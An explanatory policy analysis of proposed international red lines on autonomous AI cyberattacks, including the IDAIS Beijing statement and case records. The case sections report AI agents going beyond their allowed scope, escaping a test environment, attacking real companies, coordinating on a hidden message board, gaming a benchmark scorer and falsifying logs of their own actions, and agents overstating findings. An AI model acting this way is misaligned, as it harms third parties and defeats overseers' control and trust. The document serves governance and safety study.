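# Autonomous AI cyberattacks as a threshold for international restriction: defining serious harm and attributing responsibility

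## The proposed limit and the terms needed to apply it

An autonomous AI cyberattack is unauthorised access to computer systems, or disruption of them, in which an AI agent rather than a person makes the important decisions. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so it can take a series of actions towards a goal. A shortage of skilled people used to limit serious attacks, which needed them at nearly every step. AI agents have weakened that constraint, and since 2024 scientists, companies and governments have debated whether to set a line that no AI system may cross.

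In this debate, a red line is a limit that its proposers want no one to cross, whatever the benefit. Western and Chinese scientists wrote a one-sentence red line for cyberattacks at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. They did not specify a sum of money, a test or an authority to decide whether someone had crossed it, so anyone who wants to use it as a rule has to supply those things.

### The Beijing statement

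The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought scientists from China and the West together since October 2023 to discuss the gravest risks from AI. The second meeting took place on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the participants agreed on a consensus statement on the first day and presented its proposals to senior Chinese officials on the second. The organisers wrote that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but this does not amount to adopting the statement, which has no legal force.

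One of the five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is "No AI system should be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial ...". Three others would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval and help, from taking actions to gain undue power, and from substantially helping anyone to design weapons of mass destruction or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. The last would bar them from consistently misleading their designers or regulators about whether they might cross any of the other four.

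The newsletter *AI Safety in China #13* counts 24 signatories. The organisers' list, in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, includes three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize (Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao). Stuart Russell of Berkeley and the Tsinghua governance scholar Xue Lan also signed. Two signatories, Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance, work at Chinese companies that build large models, but nobody on the list is from the large American developers.

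The signatories asked for methods to make the red lines measurable before any real risk of crossing them arose. They said developers should have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. They also wanted governments to register the largest models and training runs, and to make access to world markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules.

### Agents, intrusions and software flaws

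A language model on its own only produces text. In an agent, software runs some of that text as instructions and feeds the result back to the model, which generates the next step. The loop repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or something stops it. With the same model, a person may approve every step or may set a goal and read the outcome hours later.

An intrusion is entry into a computer system without the owner's permission. The intruder usually finds a way in, gains wider access rights, moves to other machines and then reaches something worth taking or breaking. An intruder who only looks around may do little harm. Harm can also occur without an intrusion, as when attackers flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. The intrusion and the amount of damage are therefore separate facts, and a rule about harm needs evidence of both.

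Some intrusions rely on a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. No patch exists, so even a well-maintained system is exposed. Finding such flaws was once work for a few experts. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that a team at Berkeley, using the leading models of spring 2025, found 15 of them in open-source software. In April 2026, scientists at the fifth IDAIS meeting, in London, wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Their statement appears in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

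An open-weight model has public parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without the developer's involvement. Once a company publishes the parameters, it permanently loses the ability it would otherwise have to watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw the model. This is why the London signatories wanted particular care before open-weight releases.

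### Why attacks that need few skilled people worry governments

The expected harm from cyberattacks is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the average damage of a success. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes models that split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and how often each one attacks. AI can increase each of these factors.

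For illustration, suppose an intrusion has five stages and the attacker has a 50% chance of passing each stage it reaches. About 3% of attempts succeed. If an agent raises the chance at each stage to 80%, about 33% succeed, more than ten times as many. If agents also make attempts cheap enough that attackers launch ten times as many, expected harm rises roughly a hundredfold, even if each success does the same damage as before. In practice, defenders would respond, and Jackson and colleagues stress that the effect of AI varies a lot from one kind of attack to another.

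The labour an attack requires limits the number of attempts. Governments can track a limited set of capable groups and deter other states by threatening to retaliate, but neither approach works well against a large and changing population of individuals. The London signatories expected groups with minimal capacity to gain some state-level attack capabilities within a year, and listed hospitals, water supply, the electrical grid, financial markets and air traffic control as examples of what sophisticated attacks could shut down. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Bengio chairs, contains less dramatic evidence of the same trend. Underground markets already sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attack requires, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

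The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, gave a less alarming forecast in June 2026. According to *Five Eyes on AIs*, a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the alliance thinks the most advanced operations will probably stay with capable states, while criminals and activists use commercial or open-source tools to do more of what they already do. The two forecasts are closer than they seem, because the scientists wrote of "certain" state-level capabilities, not the best ones, and both groups expect more attackers.

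Whether any AI system had crossed the Beijing line was a separate question. In February 2026, the Safety Report stated that no one had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish, as TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* noted. This was before the July intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

### The sentence, word by word

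The words "able to" make the cyberattack line a limit on ability, so a model that has never attacked anyone can still breach it. In the line on power seeking, the signatories instead limited conduct, writing that no AI system "should take actions" of a certain kind. But ability depends on conditions. A model may refuse to attack until someone removes its safeguards, fail in an hour but succeed in a week, or break into a neglected office network but not a bank's. The drafters did not specify any of these conditions, or how often the model must succeed. The line on deception includes the word "consistently", but the cyberattack line has no equivalent.

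Joining "able to" with "resulting in" creates a further difficulty. Nobody loses money in a test, so an evaluator who sees a model take over a simulated network must then estimate how much the same skill would cost real victims. Jackson and colleagues, who call a capability a source of risk rather than a risk, regard that estimate as the hard part because damage depends on who uses the model and how well the targets defend themselves.

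"Autonomously" is not defined either. The signatories specified that self-copying meant copying "without explicit human approval and assistance", but they did not repeat the phrase for cyberattacks. This leaves unclear whether an attack is autonomous if a person picks the victim and the agent does everything else, or if the agent chooses everything, including the victim, and a person clicks "approve" once an hour without reading. If that click is enough to exempt an attack from the rule, evasion is easy. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that experts who met in London in December 2025 had the same worry about military AI, and thought outsiders would always struggle to verify whether a human overseer was merely rubber-stamping the system's proposals.

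The verb "execute" limits the cyberattack line to AI that carries out the attack itself, while the weapons line covers AI that helps people. A criminal who has a model write harmful code and then runs the operation by hand falls outside the cyberattack line, however large the theft. Much of the London statement of 2026, which came from the same circle as the Beijing sentence, concerns people misusing AI, so a government that adopted the Beijing sentence alone would leave out much of what that circle now fears.

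"Serious financial losses" has no figure attached, and it is unclear whose losses count or over what period. A loss of $200,000 could close a small firm but would barely affect a bank. An agent that steals $500 from each of 100,000 people takes $50 million, though no single victim loses much. The total also depends on whether it includes lost business and repairs or only the money taken. California's law on large AI developers, SB 53, does include a figure. According to Jackson and colleagues, it defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A threshold that high would exclude many attacks that their victims would call ruinous.

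"Equivalent harm" is at least as vague as the financial test, because nobody can say what equals a serious loss before deciding what a serious loss is. It also requires comparing harms that have no price. When a hospital turns patients away for two days, it loses some income, but people care about the patients. The theft of state secrets may cause no deaths or financial loss. Legislators can decide how to equate different harms, as the California law effectively does with 50 deaths and $1 billion, but the Beijing signatories offered no scale for doing so.

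### The Seoul commitments and the Global Call

On 21 May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting, 16 organisations agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to publish these in a safety framework. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

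The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own limit. They do not name cyberattacks among the severe risks, and they mention cybersecurity only as a way to protect the companies' unreleased models. The Beijing scientists wanted no system to have the ability, but a company that follows the Seoul text may build and sell a model that has it if the company judges the safeguards good enough. At the same summit, 27 nations went a little further on paper by agreeing to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. More than two years later, Jackson and colleagues still found the thresholds largely qualitative and too loosely worded to enforce consistently.

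The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, is a non-binding petition to governments for an international agreement on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. Two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign. More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations support it, and several senior staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed as individuals.

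The organisers endorse no particular red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats, but they do give examples. The one on cyberattacks would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure. Unlike the Beijing sentence, it bans the release of such agents rather than the capability itself, so a developer could keep one contained and still comply. It also defines the harm as damage to essential systems instead of financial loss.

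Even those sympathetic to the limit have been slow to agree on the details. At the December 2025 meeting of 76 experts from 16 countries, participants named autonomous planning and execution of cyberattacks as an unacceptable risk. But the red lines that The Future Society lists under that heading concern hidden communication between AI systems and models' access to sensitive data and infrastructure. These red lines would not forbid an autonomous attack as such, and the organisation says its lists do not represent full consensus.

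Governments will almost certainly miss the campaign's deadline. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The same week, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a globalist scheme to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The United States and China have their own separate talks.

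### What an applier has to decide

A regulator, court or group of states that turns the proposed limit into a working rule has to make six decisions. Their order matters because each decision changes what evidence is needed for the next.

1. What does the rule restrict? It can be a capability threshold, which a model crosses by what it does in tests; a use restriction, such as a ban on letting AI start an attack without human approval; or an outcome threshold, which applies once harm has happened. Under a capability threshold a developer can be in breach before any attack takes place, and the questions about autonomy and harm become forecasts.
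2. Was the attack autonomous? This means finding out which decisions the agent made, and whether a person had enough information and time to change or stop them.
3. Was the harm serious? The applier needs a sum, a method of counting towards it, and some way to judge deaths or lost services against it.
4. Who did it? Investigators have to establish which system carried out the attack and who was running it, a task known as technical attribution. If the model was open-weight, the developer may hold no record of its use.
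5. Who answers for it? The operator, who ran the agent, is the obvious candidate, but the developer who trained the model may share responsibility. A state may too, if international law treats the attack as that state's own act.
6. What follows? The consequence might be a delayed release, access for vetted users only, a fine, or a response by one state against another. A regulator can reverse a delay if the test behind it turns out to be wrong, but a state that retaliates against the wrong country cannot take it back.

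## Autonomous and partly autonomous attacks on record

The public record of attacks in which AI agents did much of the work starts in 2025 and is still short. It includes an espionage campaign, a series of intrusions by models that their developers were testing or training, and one very large theft in which AI played a smaller part. Most of the facts come from the companies whose models were involved, which hold the logs and have an interest in how people interpret them. Outside researchers also examined the logs for the most complex case, the intrusion at Hugging Face.

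### The espionage campaign of 2025

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's Claude models against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

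Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. They approved the move from surveying a target to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into the network, and which data to take in the end. Between those points, Claude worked at a speed no human team could match, often making several requests per second.

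The 80 to 90% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic applied it to the operation's hands-on work, and a share of the work is different from a share of the decisions. If an agent sends 1,000 requests and a person makes five choices, the person accounts for about 0.5% of the actions but may have made all the important decisions.

Security researchers were sceptical for other reasons. Anthropic did not name the victims or release the technical traces that other defenders would need to check its account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers were getting models to do things nobody else could get them to do. Anthropic's own account partly supported their doubts. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented credentials, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully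 autonomous attacks.

These objections cast more doubt on how much of the work Claude did than on whether the campaign happened. The incidents of 2026 make the claimed level of skill much easier to believe, although they do not confirm what happened in 2025. Anthropic gave no figure for the victims' losses.

### What OpenAI's agents were asked to do

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The other was an internal research model that, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) in which an agent has to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string called the flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards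 to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible because their targets cannot be broken through the specified flaw. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They traced the intrusion to agents that were stuck on impossible tasks and began looking for ways to cheat. Those agents found they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal software store. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging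 Face.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to cheat by calculating the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts (the records of their actions) and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents therefore broke into a company's live systems, largely to learn how to fool this check. OpenAI was not running any such check, and as Wijk and colleagues point out, an agent could have got a perfect score by submitting the calculated flag.

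The two accounts differ slightly on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that the agents expected to find models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think information about the scorer was the stronger attraction. They had AI systems label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI systems labelled 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. They labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not check the labels closely and thought the two motives often overlapped. They did not list making money or causing damage as motives.

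### What the agents reached at Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them to the message board. By the next morning agents were reading files from Hugging Face's production servers, the machines that serve its customers. That afternoon they began running their own commands on the servers.

By OpenAI's count, its agents ran code on 41 production workers (servers that process users' datasets). They took production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together). They could make changes as well as read data. One agent modified a private repository and proposed a change to Hugging Face's code, but the proposal was closed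 without reaching the live product.

The agents took much less than they could have. Hugging Face wrote in its technical report, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that the only customer assets the agents accessed were solutions to two cybersecurity benchmarks, stored in five datasets. The agents also used accounts at four other online services. According to an OpenAI update quoted in HCAMag's *OpenAI discloses more victims in rogue agent cyber incident*, they relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read from the other two.

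No loss figure is public, though Hugging Face must have spent staff time responding to the attack and replacing stolen credentials. The only large sum in the story is the $100 million worth of computing power that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for after the attack to build cyber defences, as reported in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. That request gives little indication of what the attack cost.

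Nobody at OpenAI ordered or approved the intrusion, though staff had an earlier chance to stop the testing. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a previous round of the same benchmark. OpenAI's responders found that agents were using the internal software store to exchange messages and get into the network, and the staff on call advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' activity took the store offline. OpenAI then removed their access, fixed the flaw they had used and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. On 8 July the agents behind the Hugging Face attack found a new way to exchange messages.

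The attack faded without the agents deciding to stop it. A large share of them, including the main coordinators, stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, a week before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests.

### What METR and Redwood Research concluded about the agents' reasoning

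The models in the test generate written reasoning before they act, and OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included it. Statements about what an agent "knew" or "wanted" are shorthand for what appears in that text. The text is good evidence of what the models were working towards, but it may be incomplete.

The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the assignment. Yet more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then gave its reason for going ahead: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

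The agents raised ethical objections in their reasoning, but these rarely changed much. The investigators describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third had found a way to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. It dropped the idea after another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), which shows that one agent's objection could be enough to restrain another.

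The investigators searched all the transcripts and found no case in which an agent alerted a human, and only three to six in which an agent considered it. Some agents dismissed the idea, reasoning that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to report, though they had not looked for one.

The agents also worked together in ways that make it harder to say who decided what. One agent, looking for a way to cheat, noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked on the board for credentials. Another agent found some and, the next day, worked out how to read files from Hugging Face's servers. Others reproduced its method and went on to run commands on those servers, and several took on dividing up the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinator, an agent with an unusually large budget for its task. Some agents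 gave up their chance of passing the test to gather information for the others, and many described this in their reasoning as helping the "collective".

The findings on concealment are mixed. The agents frequently reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both companies, and they developed ways to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts contain falsified entries, all of them small tests as far as the investigators could see. The agents falsified these entries to fool the imagined scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only rare, weak signs of agents trying to hide from people.

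The investigators acknowledged serious limits. They had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They could not run the research model that did about 95% of the work. There was too much text for them to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the analysis. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it misled them.

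This affects some findings more than others. The conclusion that agents knew they were out of scope comes from automated checks of only 10 to 30 transcripts, but direct quotations from several agents support it. The finding that almost no agents considered alerting humans is less certain, because it depends on an unreliable reader having missed nothing in transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Even if the true number were several times higher, it would be tiny compared with the 700 agents that joined in.

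### OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations

OpenAI went on to search its older logs for similar behaviour, and it updates its page *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* as the search proceeds. The company wrote there that it first saw the intrusion mainly as a security problem, and later as a case of models using misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, according to a 30 September update quoted in Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*.

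OpenAI sends a notice when a model bypassed an organisation's security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its services. When OpenAI cannot tell whether data was meant to be public, it leans towards notifying. It says a notice does not mean that an agent saw private information or compromised a system, so the notices are not a count of victims. One of OpenAI's categories is "agent spam", in which agents post on other people's websites.

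Fortune (2026) reports that, in one of the milder cases, a researcher linked the agents to activity at Vanderbilt University, where they requested a single campus news page tens of thousands of times. In doing so, they wrote their search queries and one user's access key into a publicly readable log.

The most serious case described in detail, apart from Hugging Face, took place in Australia in June. An agent was researching public spending on medicines when it reportedly got past repeated blocks on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website. According to the AI Incident Database, Australian officials said the agent accessed public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI says it accessed no individual patient, medical or crime records.

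OpenAI notified four Australian government bodies that its models had accessed their websites in unauthorised ways. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), however, reports that unauthorised access was confirmed only for the Medicare portal and that the agents' activity on the other sites involved public information.

In the Australian case, nobody had asked the Medicare agent to attack anything. It was working on an ordinary research question and bypassed an obstacle. The ExploitGym agents had been given hacking tasks, so they were already looking for weaknesses when they went beyond what they were allowed to do. A definition of an autonomous cyberattack that requires someone to have set an offensive goal would exclude the Australian case.

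No loss figure exists for any of the notified organisations. OpenAI has published only the cost of its own search, which covers about 50 petabytes of records and uses more than $500,000 of computing a day. Zahn reported that, one month into the search, OpenAI had found no other compromise on the scale of the one at Hugging Face, but expected to send more notices.

### The intrusions during Anthropic's tests

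OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, directly affecting three organisations. The earliest incidents took place in April, so Delangue was wrong to call the July attack on Hugging Face the first by an autonomous agent. OpenAI made a narrower claim, quoted by CyberScoop, that the attack was the first known case of an "automated agent collective" acting offensively without authorisation.

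All three incidents began with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional organisation's machines and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where Claude could look. The machines were in fact connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

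In the first incident, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, so it found the real company online and attacked that instead. Across four runs, it took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic considers this the most serious of the three incidents. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the system as real in its reasoning, but it never stopped for that reason.

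In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, expecting the fictional company's machines to install it. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. Claude obtained that company's credentials and used them to enter more of its systems. Early in the run, Claude had reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet connection was real. It then decided that the connection was not real, partly because it took the date on the systems, 2026, as evidence that the environment was staged.

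In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's internet-facing application. It later concluded that the machine was real and unconnected with the exercise, and stopped.

Anthropic thinks these incidents are closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, since Claude had been told to attack and misinformed about where it was. That is fair for most of what happened, and differs from the Hugging Face case, where the agents' reasoning showed that they knew they were out of bounds. Anthropic's view fits the first of the three incidents less well. The company says Claude carried on against a system it knew to be real because it assumed the system was part of the challenge, but it describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs. Anthropic also notes that its newest model behaved best, but warns that three unrelated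 incidents are not a controlled comparison.

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions, and the company published no estimate of losses. It disclosed a fourth case in September, and another disclosure in October concerned government websites.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Binance's investigation, human attackers spent months preparing, which included holding sham job interviews, and finally hijacked an AI tool.

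The AI tool belonged to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool was the only new element and that the thieves could have carried out every other step without AI. If Segal is right, the tool was more like a stolen key than an attacker. People chose the victim, planned the operation and decided to take the money.

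Binance is also the only case here with a known financial loss, which is more than six times the $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The cases in which agents made most of the decisions have no loss figure, and what is known of their damage suggests fairly small sums. No attack on record therefore clearly breaches the Beijing line, which requires both autonomy and serious harm. However, that line concerns what a system can do, and agents with administrator-level access to a company's live servers could have done far more damage than they did.

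The table lists the facts that any definition has to account for. "Nobody" in the approval column means no person approved an attack on the real victim, even where people had set up a test of attack skills. The table omits Anthropic's September and October disclosures.

| Case | Who set the goal | Who chose the target | Who approved the attack | Known loss | Non-financial damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
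| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Human operators | Human operators | Human operators, at about four to six points per campaign | No figure published | Intrusions into a small number of about 30 targeted organisations |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI set a hacking test; agents adopted the aim of fooling its scorer | Agents | Nobody | No figure published | Code run on 41 production workers; administrator-level access; four private repositories and benchmark solutions taken |
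| Australian Medicare statistics portal, June 2026 | OpenAI set a research task | Agent | Nobody | No figure published | Non-public files accessed; files written to an internal server |
| Anthropic test: company database | Anthropic set a hacking exercise | Claude, which took a real company for a fictional one | Nobody | No figure published | Credentials taken; several hundred rows of production data exposed |
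| Anthropic test: malicious package | Anthropic set a hacking exercise | Nobody chose the real victims; Claude was aiming at a fictional company | Nobody | No figure published | Code run on 15 systems; a security company's credentials taken and more of its systems entered |
| Anthropic test: mass scan | Anthropic set a hacking exercise | Claude, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Nobody | No figure published | One company's application compromised |
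| Binance, October 2026 | Human thieves | Human thieves | Human thieves | About $6.3 billion | Binance's own AI tool hijacked |

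## Choosing what to restrict: a capability, a use or an outcome

Whether the Hugging Face intrusion broke the proposed limit depends on whether the drafter restricts a capability, a use or an outcome.

Regulators can enforce a capability threshold before anyone attempts an attack. The main drawback is that attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. A model that can find an unknown flaw in a hospital's software can help a criminal break in or help the hospital repair it, and a test of ability gives the same result either way. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company detected and analysed the July intrusion largely with its own AI. A strict limit on cyber skills could take tools away from defenders who obey it while attackers who ignore it keep theirs.

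A use restriction allows the tools themselves, but enforcing it requires someone to observe the forbidden conduct. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that Anthropic caught the 2025 espionage campaign only because the attackers used its platform, which its staff monitor for abuse. CNAS expects the vast majority of AI-enabled attacks to be less visible. When an attacker runs an open-weight model on private hardware, no AI company has logs to inspect.

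An outcome threshold lets a court examine victims' losses instead of forecasting them, but it applies only after those losses have occurred. Whether an attack crosses the threshold also depends partly on luck. The agents at Hugging Face did far less damage than their access allowed. An outcome rule would treat them differently from agents that did more, even if the company running them had made exactly the same mistakes. Such a rule can still prevent some harm, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid causing it. It has less effect on people who cannot pay or do not expect to be caught.

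### Three sample clauses applied to Hugging Face

The numbers in these clauses are only placeholders.

- Capability clause: "No developer may operate an AI system that can take administrator-level control of a standard simulated company network, without human help, in at least three of ten attempts."
- Use clause: "The operator of an AI agent is in breach if the agent begins an attack on a computer system that no person has approved as a target."
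- Outcome clause: "The operator of an AI agent is in breach if an attack by the agent causes losses above $10 million, kills anyone or stops an essential service for more than a day."

OpenAI would probably have breached the capability clause before the attack started. Nobody ran this test, but the agents gained administrator-level access at a real company. According to OpenAI, they had escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in its internal software store. The breach is uncertain mainly because hundreds of agents worked together, and one alone might have failed. A drafter would have to specify how many copies of a model may cooperate in the test.

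The capability clause also needs an exception for testing, because it forbids running a model that is over the limit, and a developer cannot find out whether a model is over the limit without running it. OpenAI was doing this kind of testing when the intrusion happened.

Under the use clause, OpenAI was in breach by 11 July, when its agents were reading files from Hugging Face's production servers, because nobody had approved Hugging Face as a target. This depends on the clause making operators responsible for what their agents do, intended or not. If the clause said "no one may order an AI agent to attack", OpenAI would not be in breach. If it said "knowingly allow", lawyers would argue about the alert of 27 June, after which staff let the testing continue.

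A regulator could not have enforced the use clause immediately. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The clause would also permit the 2025 espionage campaign, in which people chose the targets and approved the attacks, even though ordinary criminal law forbids such hacking.

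On the public evidence, OpenAI did not breach the outcome clause. No one has published a loss figure or reported a death or a long interruption to an essential service. This might not have been clear at first, since Hugging Face was still assessing on 16 July whether the intrusion had affected customer data. The answer also depends on whether the clause counts the operator's own spending as well as victims' losses. At its reported daily cost, OpenAI's search of its old logs would pass $10 million in under three weeks.

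A drafter can combine these approaches. For example, a capability clause could determine which models need extra safeguards, a use clause could determine who broke the rules, and an outcome clause could set the penalty.

### The proposals of Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang

*Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026 by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, proposes limits for the American and Chinese governments. The American security expert Melanie Sisson, of Brookings, wrote it with the Chinese security expert Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai. Both have taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

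AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports Sisson's argument that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed explicit red lines against AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wanted protections for critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare.

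These are mainly use restrictions. Neither country would have to give up a model, and Sisson's rule would not by itself stop a government from attacking a power grid if a person gave the order. Her concern is that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or be compromised. The country under attack might not be able to tell an accident from an ordered attack, and might have only minutes to decide. The rule would make such accidents less likely but cannot rule them out, since agents can attack without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

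Governments can also agree on a use restriction, such as a rule on who may give an order, without estimating the probability of an AI-powered military crisis. Sisson wrote in an earlier essay, which Xiao quotes in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, that there is no widely accepted way to make that estimate for any such crisis. Such a rule also doesn't require governments to remove AI from nuclear command altogether, which Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) call unrealistic in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*.

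Defining the protected infrastructure will be harder. According to Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), critical infrastructure has no universally agreed definition, and many governments keep their lists secret. German law designates only some hospitals as critical for cybersecurity, so a state could disrupt a smaller one and claim to have respected the list, even if patients died. The Medicare statistics portal in the Australian case from June is also borderline, because it belongs to the health system but only publishes figures. Hugging Face is not in any of the three sectors Jiang named, so his protections might not have covered the July intrusion.

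Jiang also wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Jiang acknowledges in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that settling this will take more research on actual military systems. Even a good definition has limits. Keating (2026) argues in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that involving a human does not remove the dangers of AI-enabled weapons. By mid-September neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals, which also include a hotline for AI incidents.

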